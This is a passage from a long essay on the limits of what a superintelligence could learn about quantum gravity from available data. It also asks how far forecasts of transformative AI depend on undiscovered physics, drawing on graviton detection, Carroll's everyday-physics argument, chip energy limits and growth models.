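Physicists could also look for slight traces of quantum gravity at energies that colliders already reach. In a collision at energy E, the usual estimate for the size of such an effect is (E/E_P)², where E_P is the Planck energy. For the Large Hadron Collider this is about 10⁻³⁰. Random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of collisions, so measuring a rate that precisely would take about 10⁶⁰ collisions. The collider has produced fewer than 10¹⁷. A superintelligence that analyzed the same collisions would face the same random error.

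### Catching one graviton

Gravitons are part of the effective quantum theory of gravity, so in principle physicists could look for them at energies far below the Planck energy. But the physicist Freeman Dyson doubted that anyone could ever detect a single graviton.

One of Dyson's reasons concerned LIGO, whose laser beams travel along arms four kilometers long. A typical gravitational wave changes the length of an arm by about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ meters and contains some 10³⁶ gravitons. The change in length is proportional to the square root of the number of gravitons, so a single graviton would change it by about 4 × 10⁻³⁷ meters, a fortieth of the Planck length, the distance that corresponds to the Planck energy. Looking for gravitons emitted by atoms is no more promising. For one typical transition, an excited atom would emit a graviton about once in 10⁴⁰ seconds, and the universe is less than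 10¹⁸ seconds old. Dyson also argued against detectors that turn gravitons into photons, as *Spin gravitational resonance and graviton detection* (2016) recounts.

Tony Rothman and Stephen Boughn checked his reasoning. In *Aspects of Graviton Detection*, they imagined a detector limited only by the mass, energy and age of the universe. They calculated that it would catch a few gravitons, but none once they allowed for background noise. They found no law against detecting a graviton, but the practical obstacles looked overwhelming.

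Tobar, Manikandan and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting single gravitons with quantum sensing*, proposed a way around these obstacles. Instead of looking for a wave that contains one graviton, they would use an ordinary wave and a detector that absorbs one graviton out of the 10³⁶. The detector is a metal bar that vibrates at a particular frequency. In quantum mechanics, the bar's vibration can gain energy only in whole steps. Experimenters would cool the vibration to its lowest state and watch for a jump of one step as a wave went by. For a steady wave at the right frequency, the number of jumps per second is

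Γ = v²Mh²/(4π³ħ),

where v is the speed of sound in the bar, M is its mass and h is the strength of the wave. An 1,800-kilogram aluminum bar and a wave of strength 5 × 10⁻²² give about one jump per second.

Waves from colliding stars sweep past the right frequency quickly. For the neutron-star collision that LIGO detected in 2017, Tobar and colleagues calculated that a beryllium bar of only about 15 kilograms would have been suitable for absorbing a single graviton. The chance of seeing exactly one step would have been 37 percent at best, since a lighter bar would usually absorb nothing and a heavier one would often absorb several gravitons. The bar's surroundings would have to be within a thousandth of a degree of absolute zero, or heat could cause the same step. LIGO would confirm that a wave was passing when the step occurred.

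This is encouraging for people who expect intelligence to find ways around a lack of data. Good physicists had studied the problem and thought it hopeless, but a cleverer arrangement offered a way around it without more energy. More ideas have followed. For example, *'Seeing' the quantum ripples of spacetime* (2026) proposes a detector that emits a photon when it absorbs a graviton.

However, a jump might be weaker evidence than it seems. *Graviton detection and the quantization of gravity* (Carney, Domcke and Rodd, 2023) shows that a classical wave would make a quantum detector click in the same way, because the jumps can come from the detector alone. The same is true of light. Einstein explained the photoelectric effect with photons, but a classical light wave acting on quantum electrons produces the same pattern of clicks.

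To rule out a classical wave, experimenters would need a result it can't produce, such as clicks that vary less than random ones. The count from a classical wave has a variance no smaller than its mean, whereas gravitons arriving at perfectly regular intervals would give a perfect detector the same count every minute. But a detector that catches only a fraction η of those gravitons would record a variance of (1 − η) times the mean, and with η at about 10⁻³⁶, nobody could distinguish that from the mean itself. Carney and colleagues conclude that such a measurement is probably impossible in practice. It would also need a source of unusual gravitational waves, and nobody knows of one.

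### Too many theories, or too few

Even if physicists established that gravity is quantum, they would still have to choose a theory. String theory, loop quantum gravity and other candidates all contain gravitons or something that behaves like them at low energies. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the available evidence fits several incompatible theories.

String theory has its own version of the problem. It needs extra dimensions of space, which physicists suppose are curled up too small to see. The dimensions can curl into many shapes, and fields can thread the holes in each shape with different strengths. If a shape has 500 holes and the field through each hole can have ten strengths, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ combinations, the figure physicists usually quote. Each combination is a solution of the theory with its own particles and forces.

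Laboratory data could not single out one of them. The Standard Model, with masses for neutrinos included, has about 26 numbers that physicists can only measure. Suppose that they knew each number to ten digits, which is far better than they know most of them, and that the solutions were spread evenly over the possible values. Each number would then rule out all but one solution in 10¹⁰, and all 26 together would leave

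10⁵⁰⁰ / 10²⁶⁰ = 10²⁴⁰

solutions. These could agree about every experiment so far and disagree about what happens at the Planck scale. In reality nobody has found even one solution that matches the Standard Model in every detail, so string theorists have both too many solutions and, so far, none that they know to be right.

In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford points out that scientists often accept a theory because they have ruled out its rivals, which is sound only if the true theory was among those they considered. Astronomers in 1800 had excellent reasons to prefer Newton's theory of gravity to every alternative they knew. General relativity fitted their observations equally well, but nobody had conceived of it. Stanford calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives. He argues that scientists have missed such alternatives so often that they are probably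 missing some now.

A machine that searched through far more theories than people can would probably ease Stanford's problem, unless it had learned to look only where people look. It would also make underdetermination more obvious. Suppose the existing evidence fits one in every million wrong theories. Physicists who have thought of ten theories will rarely find more than one that fits, and may well believe it. A machine that considers a billion will find about a thousand wrong theories that fit, and perhaps the right one too. Those rivals were possible all along, so the physicists who believed the only fitting theory they had found were overconfident.

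A long search increases the risk that a wrong theory will match something by luck. Farmer would want to know how many candidates an AI's developers had tried before they published the one that fitted. If each of 1,000 wrong theories has a one in 1,000 chance of giving the right value for some known quantity, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. The known value may also have been in the AI's training data. Farmer would be much more impressed by a numerical prediction, with its uncertainty, that the developers published before anyone had the data.

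The longer list is also useful because it shows experimenters where the theories disagree. If half of the remaining theories predict one result and half predict another, an experiment will eliminate about half of them. Ten such experiments would reduce a thousand theories to one, and about 800 would do the same for 10²⁴⁰ theories, if anyone could carry them out.

### Three frames of a falling apple

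Eliezer Yudkowsky starts from similar arithmetic and reaches a much more optimistic conclusion. On average, one bit of data can eliminate at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. But a thousand bits could in principle pick out one hypothesis from 2¹⁰⁰⁰, and a single photograph contains millions of bits. In his 2008 story "That Alien Message", a civilization full of Einsteins receives a few crude pictures from another universe and works out much of its physics, partly by spending ten years on each picture. He thinks real scientists, including Einstein, use data far less efficiently.

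He therefore claimed that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame and be seriously considering it, though it might still prefer Newton's theory.

A computational physicist who blogs as titotal replied in 2023 by working out what the frames contain. Newton's law says that masses attract one another, so two apples falling side by side should drift together. For apples of 0.1 kilograms that are half a meter apart, the force is

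F = Gm²/r² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons.

A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder than the other apple's gravity pulls on it. At 30 frames a second, three frames span a fifteenth of a second, in which each apple would move toward the other by less than a thousandth of the width of an atom. (The acceleration titotal gives is ten times too small, but even at the correct figure a webcam couldn't detect the movement.) The camera would record only two apples falling side by side, which on the face of it is evidence against the idea that masses attract.

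The machine would also have simpler explanations, such as that the ground pulls on everything equally or that the camera is on an accelerating spaceship. To reach Newton's explanation, it would have to assume that an object out of sight had 10²⁵ times the mass of anything in the picture. General relativity would be even harder to reach, because over three frames its predictions differ from Newton's by less than the width of an atom, and the machine could attribute even that difference to a slightly different value of g. titotal adds that the pictures in the post came from computer graphics, whose code contains neither theory.

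In 1798, Henry Cavendish measured the gravitational attraction between objects in a room, but he needed heavy lead balls, a very delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out drafts. titotal argues more generally that experimenters have to isolate an effect before anyone can learn from it. Even millions of bits of data can't help us choose between theories that predict the same data.

titotal reads Yudkowsky as saying that the machine would deduce the theory, whereas he says only that it would consider it. The weaker claim is more plausible. A mind that already knew the geometry of curved spaces might list general relativity among the possible laws of motion, along with a vast number of others. But the physicists of today already have lists. They need a reason to choose, and the apple does not provide one.

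### Old numbers

Better minds might still get more out of the data that physicists already have. The 26 unexplained numbers in the Standard Model are an obvious place to look. A theory that gave the right values for several of them without adjustable parameters would have strong support, even without new experiments.

The physicist Yoshio Koide found a hint of this kind in the early 1980s. The electron has two heavier relatives, the muon and the tau, and he noticed that their three masses obey

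(mₑ + m_μ + m_τ) / (√mₑ + √m_μ + √m_τ)² ≈ 2/3.

The measured mass of the tau was then about 1,784 MeV, and the formula required 1,777. Later experiments found 1,777, and the formula now holds to within about one part in 100,000. After more than 40 years nobody has an accepted explanation for this, and it may be a coincidence, though it looks like a successful prediction. A superintelligence might find the explanation, but it might also find thousands of equally neat formulas that mean nothing, since a search through enough short formulas will match any number to five digits.

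### Whether gravity can entangle two masses

New evidence about quantum gravity might come from a laboratory bench. In 2017 Sougato Bose and colleagues, and independently Chiara Marletto and Vlatko Vedral, proposed testing whether gravity can entangle two small objects. Each object would be in a superposition of two places, left and right. The pair would then have four possible arrangements. The objects would be equally far apart when both were on the left or both on the right, closer together in one of the mixed arrangements and farther apart in the other. Their gravitational energy depends on this distance. In quantum mechanics, energy makes the phase of a state change with time, and the phase determines how amplitudes add or cancel. For objects of mass m at a distance d, gravity changes the phase over a time t by

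φ = Gm²t/(ħd).

Suppose each mass is 10⁻¹⁴ kilograms and its two places are 250 micrometers apart. In the closest arrangement the masses are 200 micrometers apart, so φ is about 0.8 radians after 2.5 seconds. It is about 0.35 in each of the two middle arrangements and 0.2 in the widest. If the objects were independent, the phases for the closest and widest arrangements would add up to the same total as the phases for the two middle ones. The totals are 1.0 and 0.7, so the objects have become entangled.

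Bose, Marletto and their colleagues argue that two objects can't become entangled if they interact only through a classical field. Some physicists dispute the argument's assumptions, but the experiment would still be a severe test of Oppenheim's idea that gravity is classical.

The test is also very difficult. The molecules that physicists put into superpositions of different positions in a 2019 experiment weighed about 4 × 10⁻²³ kilograms, over 200 million times less than the masses this test would use. Every other influence, including stray electric forces, would have to be weaker than the gravity between two specks of dust. Tobar and colleagues consider such tests far beyond current experiments. A positive result would not favor string theory over its quantum rivals, because the effective quantum theory of gravity already predicts entanglement.

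### Long distances and the early universe

Astronomers can sometimes detect an effect that is far too small for any laboratory, because the effect builds up as light travels for billions of years. Some physicists have suggested that space-time is grainy at the Planck scale and that this slows light by a fraction of about E/E_P, the photon's energy divided by the Planck energy. For a photon of 31 GeV, the fraction is 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁸. In 2009 the Fermi space telescope detected such a photon from an explosion about seven billion light-years away. Slowing by that fraction would delay the photon by about 0.6 seconds, or roughly one second once the expansion of the universe is included. The photon arrived within 0.9 seconds of the start of the explosion, and observations of later explosions have set stricter limits on any such slowing.

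So physicists have tested one idea about the Planck scale without an accelerator. The method worked because the suggested effect was proportional to E/E_P. If it were proportional to the square of that ratio, the delay would be about 10⁻¹⁸ seconds, and no telescope would detect it.

The early universe is another substitute for an accelerator. Many cosmologists think that space expanded extremely fast in its first moments, at energies of perhaps 10¹⁶ GeV, only about a thousand times lower than the Planck energy. Gravitational waves from that time would have left a faint pattern in the oldest light in the sky, and astronomers are still looking for it. They can't repeat the expansion under different conditions, as experimenters can with collisions in an accelerator.

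Measurements of dark energy may also help test string theory. Some string theorists conjecture that no solution of their theory allows a positive dark energy that stays constant forever. If they are right, the hints that dark energy is changing count in favor of string theory, and firm evidence that it is constant would count against it. But the conjecture is unproved, and string theorists could give it up rather than the theory.

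### Looking for collisions that nobody predicted

At the Large Hadron Collider, physicists usually start from a theory, work out what a new particle would look like and search for it. They can miss a particle that no theory predicted. In anomaly detection, a program instead learns what ordinary collisions look like and then picks out the ones that do not fit.

In *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment*, Vami (2026) describes how physicists at CMS, one of the collider's large detectors, used five such methods to look for heavy particles that decay into two unusual sprays of lighter ones. As a check, they showed that the technique could find the top quark in real data without labels marking which collisions contained one. In *Search for Beyond the Standard Model physics with anomaly detection*, the ATLAS Collaboration (2025), which runs another detector, applied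 the idea to collisions that produced at least four electrons or muons and found no significant excess over the Standard Model's predictions. Physicists have not yet seen a clear signal of anything beyond the Standard Model at the collider.

These programs also help choose which of the collider's 40 million collisions a second to keep. Two anomaly-detection programs now run on chips in CMS's first filter and selected more than four billion collisions there in 2024. This partly addresses the worry that a machine would be given only the data people had decided to keep.

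Searching in many places makes false alarms more likely, just as trying many theories does. At the 5 sigma standard, background alone has about a one in 3.5 million chance of producing such a signal. If a program looks in a million independent places, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 25 percent. Even a real anomaly would show only that the Standard Model had failed, not what should replace it. It would probably concern physics at around 10⁴ GeV, leaving most of the gap to the Planck scale unexplored.

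### Experiments designed by machines

AI may help most by designing better experiments. Mario Krenn began working on this as a student in Vienna, when he and his group could not find a way to arrange their equipment to produce a certain quantum effect. According to the University of Vienna's *Artificial Intelligence Suggests New Physics Experiments*, he described the components mathematically, wrote a search program in a few hours and left it running overnight, and by morning it had proposed a solution.

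Krenn's later software, PyTheus, represents an optical experiment as a network of points and lines. It starts with a very general network, calculates how far the output is from the quantum state that the physicists want, and adjusts the network until the difference disappears. Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* describes how Krenn's student Soren Arlt used it to look for a way to entangle two photons that had never interacted. The design it produced was so unlike the standard one from 1993 that Krenn was sure it was wrong. But it was simpler, and in December 2024 a team in China reported that they had built it and it worked.

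Rana Adhikari of Caltech used related software to look for improvements to LIGO. The first designs were incomprehensible. After the team simplified them, one still had a strange feature, an extra three-kilometer ring in which light circulated before reaching the detector. It took months to work out that the ring reduced quantum noise, apparently by a principle that Russian physicists had described decades earlier but nobody had tried. Adhikari estimates that the design would have made LIGO 10 to 15 percent more sensitive from the start. Its range would have increased by the same percentage, so it would have covered a third to a half more space and should have detected correspondingly more collisions of stars and black holes.

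A review in Nature in September 2026 found similar results for particle detectors and neutrino antennas. Techno-Science reports that in several of the studies the machines' designs matched or beat those of specialists, and that some were later built. People still chose the scientific question, the constraints and the measure of success.

Newer systems do more of the work of designing, setting up and running experiments, mostly in simulation so far. Hill and Ryoo (2026), in *GRACE*, gave an AI agent descriptions of past particle experiments, and it proposed changes in line with upgrades that physicists already considered priorities. In *QuOptLab* (2026), an agent with a simulated robot arm takes measurements, looks for the source of its errors and alters the experiment. One of the six case studies in *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics* (2026) used AI agents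 to prepare a real magnetic-resonance spectrometer for use.

All of this software relies on the known laws to predict how the equipment will behave. It can make a detector more sensitive, which may reveal something nobody expected. But unless somebody supplies a candidate law, it cannot simulate that law's effects at the Planck scale and design an experiment to look for them. The entanglement test suits it better, because physicists can already calculate how two masses should behave if gravity is quantum and if it is not. The difficulty is keeping heavy objects in superposition long enough while shielding them from everything else, and these programs have already surprised experts with their solutions to engineering problems of that kind.

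## How far forecasts of transformative AI depend on unknown physics

AI could greatly change the world even if nobody ever gets the evidence to settle which theory of quantum gravity is right. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Forecasters disagree about when it will arrive and how far it will go, but few of their disagreements are about physics. The table sorts forecasts by what they depend on.

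| Forecast | What it needs | What an undiscovered law could change |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes over AI research within years | Capable agents, computing power, good research judgment | Almost nothing |
| AI and robots do most work within decades | The same, plus factories, energy and materials | Very little |
| Growth continues until physical limits stop it | An estimate of those limits | How high the limits are |
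| Civilization reaches technological maturity and spreads to other galaxies | The complete laws, including those of dark energy | Possibly everything |

### Automating research and other work

The forecasts with the earliest dates are about AI doing AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had built an automated research intern, which can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A November report with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates that agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23 percent in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent.

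People still came up with most of the ideas behind OpenAI's models. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that researchers working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra. Some of them had developed ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra in conversation with OpenAI's coding assistant. Other researchers complained that agents lack "research taste". One had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for long.

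*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, takes this kind of progress to its extreme. In it, AI systems take over coding, then AI research, and soon become superintelligent. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the scenario and the group's more recent updates predict much faster progress than the evidence from real work supports. He compares them with OpenAI's figures on the length of task that its agents complete 80 percent of the time. That length grew much more slowly from June to October than the scenario implies.

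Naam is right to prefer real work to benchmarks, but these figures are hard to interpret. Researchers choose which tasks to give their agents, and Infobae notes that OpenAI warned that changes in those choices may explain part of the improvement. The figures can also understate progress. If researchers trust a better agent with messier tasks, its success rate can stay flat while its ability grows.

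Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks many fundamental advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Yet OpenAI attributes its unusually fast progress in 2026 mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only partly to automation. The boldest forecasts rely on a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, and that loop had therefore started but was not yet the main cause of progress.

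OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort, and computing power to limit progress too. If agents did 90 percent of a project instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the project would go only ten times faster. In other kinds of work, poor feedback may limit progress. Sotala cites research finding that chess masters and weather forecasters develop real expertise while stockbrokers and clinical psychologists often do not, partly because their work rarely shows them whether they were right. Machines that learn from practice may have the same problem.

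None of these obstacles involves an unknown law. Near-term forecasts would depend on unknown physics if human intelligence did, as Penrose suspects. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) raises the related possibility that chaos in the brain amplifies quantum effects in ways an ordinary computer cannot reproduce. If so, AI might never match every human ability. But the page also points out that AI could transform the world without being completely general.

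### Carroll's argument about everyday physics

New physics could still affect these forecasts if it were present in ordinary matter, where engineers might discover it by accident. In *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (2021), the physicist Sean Carroll argues that it almost certainly is not. He claims that physicists already know all the laws underlying everyday life, at the level of particles and forces. He doesn't claim that they can explain economics or psychology, or that physics is nearly complete.

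He starts by arguing that the deepest theory, whatever it is, should look at low energies like a quantum field theory, in which particles are ripples in fields. This follows, at least roughly, if quantum mechanics and relativity hold, distant experiments don't affect one another, and the world contains things that behave like particles.

Physicists already have such a theory in the Core Theory, which combines the Standard Model with a quantum version of weak gravity. It agrees with every experiment so far at everyday energies. Carroll sets a generous upper limit for everyday energies, at 10⁹ electronvolts (eV) per particle. Chemical reactions involve a few eV, and the nuclear reactions in the Sun involve less than 10⁸ eV. Colliders have tested the theory thoroughly up to about 10¹¹ eV.

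Within this framework, the Core Theory could be wrong only if the known fields behave differently than physicists think or if there are unknown fields.

Unknown physics at high energies does change how the known fields behave, by adding extra terms to the equations. But at an energy E, a typical extra term has an effect of about (E/Λ)² or less, where Λ is the energy up to which physicists have tested the theory. For a chemical reaction at 10 eV, this is

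(10/10¹¹)² = 10⁻²⁰,

which no chemist would ever notice.

To rule out unknown fields that matter, Carroll uses a property called crossing symmetry. If an unknown particle can bounce off an electron, then an electron and its antiparticle can collide and produce the unknown particle. Experimenters at an earlier CERN collider looked for such particles indirectly, by measuring how quickly a heavy particle called the Z boson decays. The more kinds of light particle it can decay into, the faster it decays. The measured rate corresponds to 2.984 ± 0.008 kinds of neutrino, and physicists know of three. So there is no light unknown particle that interacts with ordinary matter as strongly as neutrinos do. Neutrinos interact so weakly that of the roughly 10²¹ that pass through a person in a lifetime, only about one hits an atom.

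Colliders could have missed heavier particles, but these must be rare, or astronomers would have noticed their gravity. If they have masses of 10¹¹ eV, there can be at most about three in every liter of space around us. An unknown force could also come from a field whose particles, like gravity's, are too elusive to detect one at a time. But experiments comparing the pull between objects made of different materials show that any new force with a range of more than a tenth of a millimeter must be weaker than gravity. At the scale of an atom, a new force must be less than a millionth as strong as electromagnetism.

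Carroll concludes that new particles and forces probably exist but have no noticeable effect on everyday things. He adds that the last newly discovered particle or force that anyone put to practical use was arguably the pion, found in 1947. Since then, engineers have found cleverer ways to use the particles and forces they already had. Even quantum computers rely on laws that physicists have known for more than half a century.

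Known laws can still produce surprises. In 1986 two physicists in Zurich discovered that certain ceramics conduct electricity without resistance at temperatures far higher than most experts thought possible. The ceramics obey the Core Theory, but nobody had worked out that they would behave this way. If a superintelligence invents technologies that amaze people, most of those technologies will probably also rely on unforeseen consequences of known laws.

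### Could the framework itself be wrong?

Carroll says that Newton's theory gave no indication of where it would fail, whereas an effective field theory comes with an estimate of the energies at which it will. Carroll's argument therefore depends heavily on the effective field theory framework, because the estimate is only as reliable as that framework.

Carroll calls the reasoning behind his starting point a "folk theorem", a term he takes from the physicist Steven Weinberg. In *What is Quantum Field Theory, and What Did We Think It Is?*, Weinberg admits that nobody has formulated the theorem precisely and that string theory is a counterexample to one version of it. But he adds that these problems count only against the idea that the final theory is a quantum field theory. Carroll needs only the low-energy version, and string theory looks like a quantum field theory at low energies.

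*A Problem of Scale*, by the philosopher Laura Ruetsche (2025), examines the mathematics more closely. Physicists imagine a space of possible high-energy theories and show that nearly all of them look alike at low energies. *Challenges to Effective Realism* reports a worry from her earlier work that this space may not contain every possibility. If the true theory lies outside it, the result does not apply.

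In the newer paper she also questions a convenient step in the calculation. Every extra term has a coupling, a number that measures its strength. For the kind of term that matters here, the coupling g has units of 1/energy², so physicists write it as

g = k/Λ²,

where k is a pure number. If k is about 1, the effect at energy E is about (E/Λ)², as in Carroll's argument. But if k were 10²⁰, the effect on a chemical reaction would be enormous. Ruetsche asks whether a step that physicists take because it makes the analysis easier can support conclusions about the world.

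This is a fair challenge to the idea that theory alone guarantees Carroll's conclusion. Much of the support for that conclusion comes from experiments. The Standard Model's best predictions are accurate to about one part in a trillion, so experiments would already have detected a k of 10²⁰. *On the eve of the LHC* (2008) argued that the separation between known and unknown physics rests on this agreement with data and not on theory. The Large Hadron Collider has since tested the Standard Model at much higher energies, and the agreement has held.

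The argument is less secure for arrangements of matter that nobody has tested precisely. Carroll admits that a force could in principle depend on how particles are arranged, so that a human brain produced it but a cantaloupe made of the same particles did not. Adlam (2024) makes this possibility a little less strange by arguing in *Quantum Field Theory and the Limits of Reductionism* that quantum field theory, as physicists now understand it, does not require large-scale events to depend entirely on small-scale ones. But she doesn't claim to have shown that they are ever independent, and nobody has evidence of a force like the one Carroll describes.

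Carroll claims that known physics is a complete account of ordinary matter. Near-term forecasts of transformative AI require only that it be enough to build better chips, robots and power stations. If Carroll is wrong, technology might advance further than people expect, but existing machines would still work.

### How much room is left on a chip

Known physics does limit how much computing anyone can get from a given amount of energy. In 1961 Rolf Landauer showed that erasing a bit must release at least

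kT ln 2

of heat, where T is the temperature and k is now Boltzmann's constant. Erasing turns two possible states, 0 and 1, into one. The entropy of the memory falls, so the entropy of its surroundings has to rise. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, the minimum is

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, can do about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on 16-bit numbers and uses about 700 watts. Each operation therefore takes

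700 / (9.9 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules,

or about 250 million times the Landauer limit for one bit. Newer chips do better, but not by enough to change the picture.

The true gap is much smaller because each operation erases many bits. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimate in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* that even the best possible chip would have to switch 30 to 3,000 transistors to do one operation on 4-bit numbers. An operation on 16-bit numbers might need 16 times as many, because the number of transistors in a simple multiplier grows roughly with the square of the number of bits. If an operation typically takes 5,000 switches and each erases a bit, the H100 uses about 50,000 times the minimum energy.

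Today's chip technology cannot get near even that minimum. A transistor that held a bit with only the Landauer energy would constantly lose it to thermal noise, so a reliable one needs perhaps 10 to 100 times as much. Charging the wires between transistors also takes energy, and engineers have hardly reduced the amount per centimeter in the last decade or two. Taking all this into account, Ho and colleagues put the limit for present chip technology at about 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule, roughly 200 times the efficiency of 2023 chips. The efficiency of AI chips had been doubling about every 2.7 years. A 200-fold improvement takes between seven and eight doublings, so at that rate chips would reach the limit in the early 2040s.

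Engineers could go further with reversible computers, which never erase anything, so the input can always be worked out from the output. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) calls this the only way around the Landauer limit and says classical physics sets no known minimum on the energy such computers use. Reversible computers would require very different chips but no new laws of physics.

AI may have more room to improve through better programs than through better chips. Estimates of the computing needed to match the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts, vary widely. According to AI Impacts, multiplying the number of synapses by how often neurons fire gives between 10¹² and 10¹⁷ operations per second. An H100 chip is already within that range. If the right figure is near the lower end, better programs could make AI far more capable on existing chips.

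People could also use much more energy. Civilization uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, while the Earth receives about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight. Capturing 1 percent of that sunlight would provide about 85 times as much energy as people use now. With chips 200 times as efficient, the same share of the energy supply could power about 17,000 times as much computing. Known physics therefore leaves ample room for transformative AI, even without counting better programs, reversible computers or anything in space.

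### A simple model of growth

The limits may be far away, but forecasters also want to know how quickly technology will approach them. Let A be the level of technology, R the amount of research effort and g the rate at which A grows. A simple model is

g = cRᵏ/Aᵝ, with k = λ,

where c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. If λ = 1, doubling the effort doubles growth. If λ = 1/2, it raises growth by only 41 percent, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β = 1, each doubling of technology halves the growth that the same effort produces.

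Now suppose that AI does the research, and that better technology provides proportionately more of it. R is then proportional to A, and

g ∝ A^(λ−β).

Growth accelerates only if λ is greater than β. Each doubling of technology makes growth 19 percent faster if λ − β = 0.25 and 16 percent slower if λ − β = −0.25. In the second case, technology keeps improving without an explosion. Chalmers's proportionality thesis is a less exact version of the same condition.

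Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb (2020) provide the best-known evidence in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* For decades, engineers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. But by 2014 it took more than 18 times as many researchers to keep up this pace as it had in the early 1970s. In that time the number of transistors doubled about 21 times, and the research effort doubled about 4.2 times. For growth to stay constant, R^λ has to rise exactly as fast as A^β, so

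β/λ ≈ 4.2/21 = 0.2.

For the whole American economy, Bloom and his colleagues found that β is about 3 if λ is 1. This suggests that automated research would slow down, whereas the evidence from chips suggests that it would accelerate.

The model suits computing better than it suits the whole economy. If chips or programs become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many AI researchers for the same money. But the number of AI researchers could grow much faster than the economy's overall productivity. If R rose in proportion to A⁴, for example, growth would accelerate even with λ = 1 and β = 3.

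Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, apply similar reasoning to software in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* They argue that better programs could speed up the search for still better programs even if nobody made any more chips. In this model, the outcome depends on whether λ/β exceeds 1, and they think the evidence suggests it could. The evidence is thin because the records cover only a few kinds of program and a short period. They also discuss whether a shortage of computing power for experiments would stop the process.

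If λ is greater than β, the equation eventually gives an absurd answer. Suppose that A starts at 1, grows by 10 percent a year and has λ − β = 0.25. A would then reach infinity after 1/(0.25 × 0.1) = 40 years. Physical limits must prevent this, and the simplest way to include them is to multiply growth by a ceiling factor:

g ∝ A^(λ−β) × (1 − A/A_max).

When A is 1 percent of A_max, the factor is 0.99, so the ceiling slows growth by 1 percent. It halves growth only when A reaches half of A_max. If A_max is a million times today's level, technology in the example would reach 1 percent of A_max after about 36 years, when it would be growing by about 100 percent a year. If an undiscovered law then raised the ceiling a hundredfold, growth would speed up by only about 1 percent.

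Nobody has derived this factor from physics, however, and a ceiling could slow growth much earlier. If the factor were

1 − log A/log A_max,

growth would already have fallen by two thirds at the same point.

The history of chips gives some reason to worry about this. According to figures that Ho and colleagues cite, the energy efficiency of computers doubled every 1.5 years until 2000 and every 2.7 years after that. If chips in 2023 were at 1/200 of the limit, chips in 2000 were at roughly 1/70,000. Progress slowed long before the simple ceiling factor would have had any effect, largely because engineers could no longer keep lowering the voltage as they made transistors smaller.

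But the obstacle was leaking current, which physicists understand well. Known physics may slow progress sooner than the model implies, and if Carroll is right, discovering a new law is unlikely to help.

### Where an unknown law would matter

Unknown physics can make a careful forecast wrong. In 1890 a careful forecaster might have assumed that no fuel could release much more energy than coal, which gives about 3 × 10⁷ joules per kilogram. Nuclear fission, which nobody knew about then, releases about 8 × 10¹³ joules per kilogram of uranium-235, nearly three million times as much.

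People who expect similar discoveries today have a weaker case than the precedent of the 1890s suggests. Physicists in 1890 could not explain why the Sun was still shining or why each element gives off its own colors of light, and within a few years they discovered radioactivity in ordinary rocks. They had plenty of evidence that their theories failed at everyday energies. Physicists now have puzzles about dark matter, dark energy and quantum gravity, but none of these shows up in laboratory experiments on ordinary materials.

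An energy source based on new physics would probably also bring a smaller gain. Fusing hydrogen into helium turns about 0.7 percent of its mass into energy. If a new theory showed how to convert all of the mass cheaply, a kilogram would yield about 140 times as much energy as it does in fusion. To get more than that, someone would have to overturn E = mc² or the conservation of energy.

Forecasts about the very long run do depend on physics that is still uncertain. The clearest example is dark energy, which speeds up the expansion of the universe. If it stays constant, a spacecraft that left today at nearly the speed of light could reach only galaxies that are now within about 16 billion light-years, a region that makes up about 5 percent of the volume astronomers can observe. If dark energy fades away completely, the limit disappears, and travelers could eventually reach any galaxy. If it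 grows stronger, they could reach fewer than if it stays constant. The weak hints that dark energy is changing therefore matter a great deal for estimates of how large civilization could ultimately become.

Dark energy also affects how much computing a civilization could ever do. The Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, is proportional to temperature, so erasing a bit can take less energy in a colder universe. If dark energy is constant, the temperature of empty space will never fall below about 2 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, which would in principle still allow about 10³² times as many erasures per joule as room temperature does. Without constant dark energy, there might be no minimum temperature.

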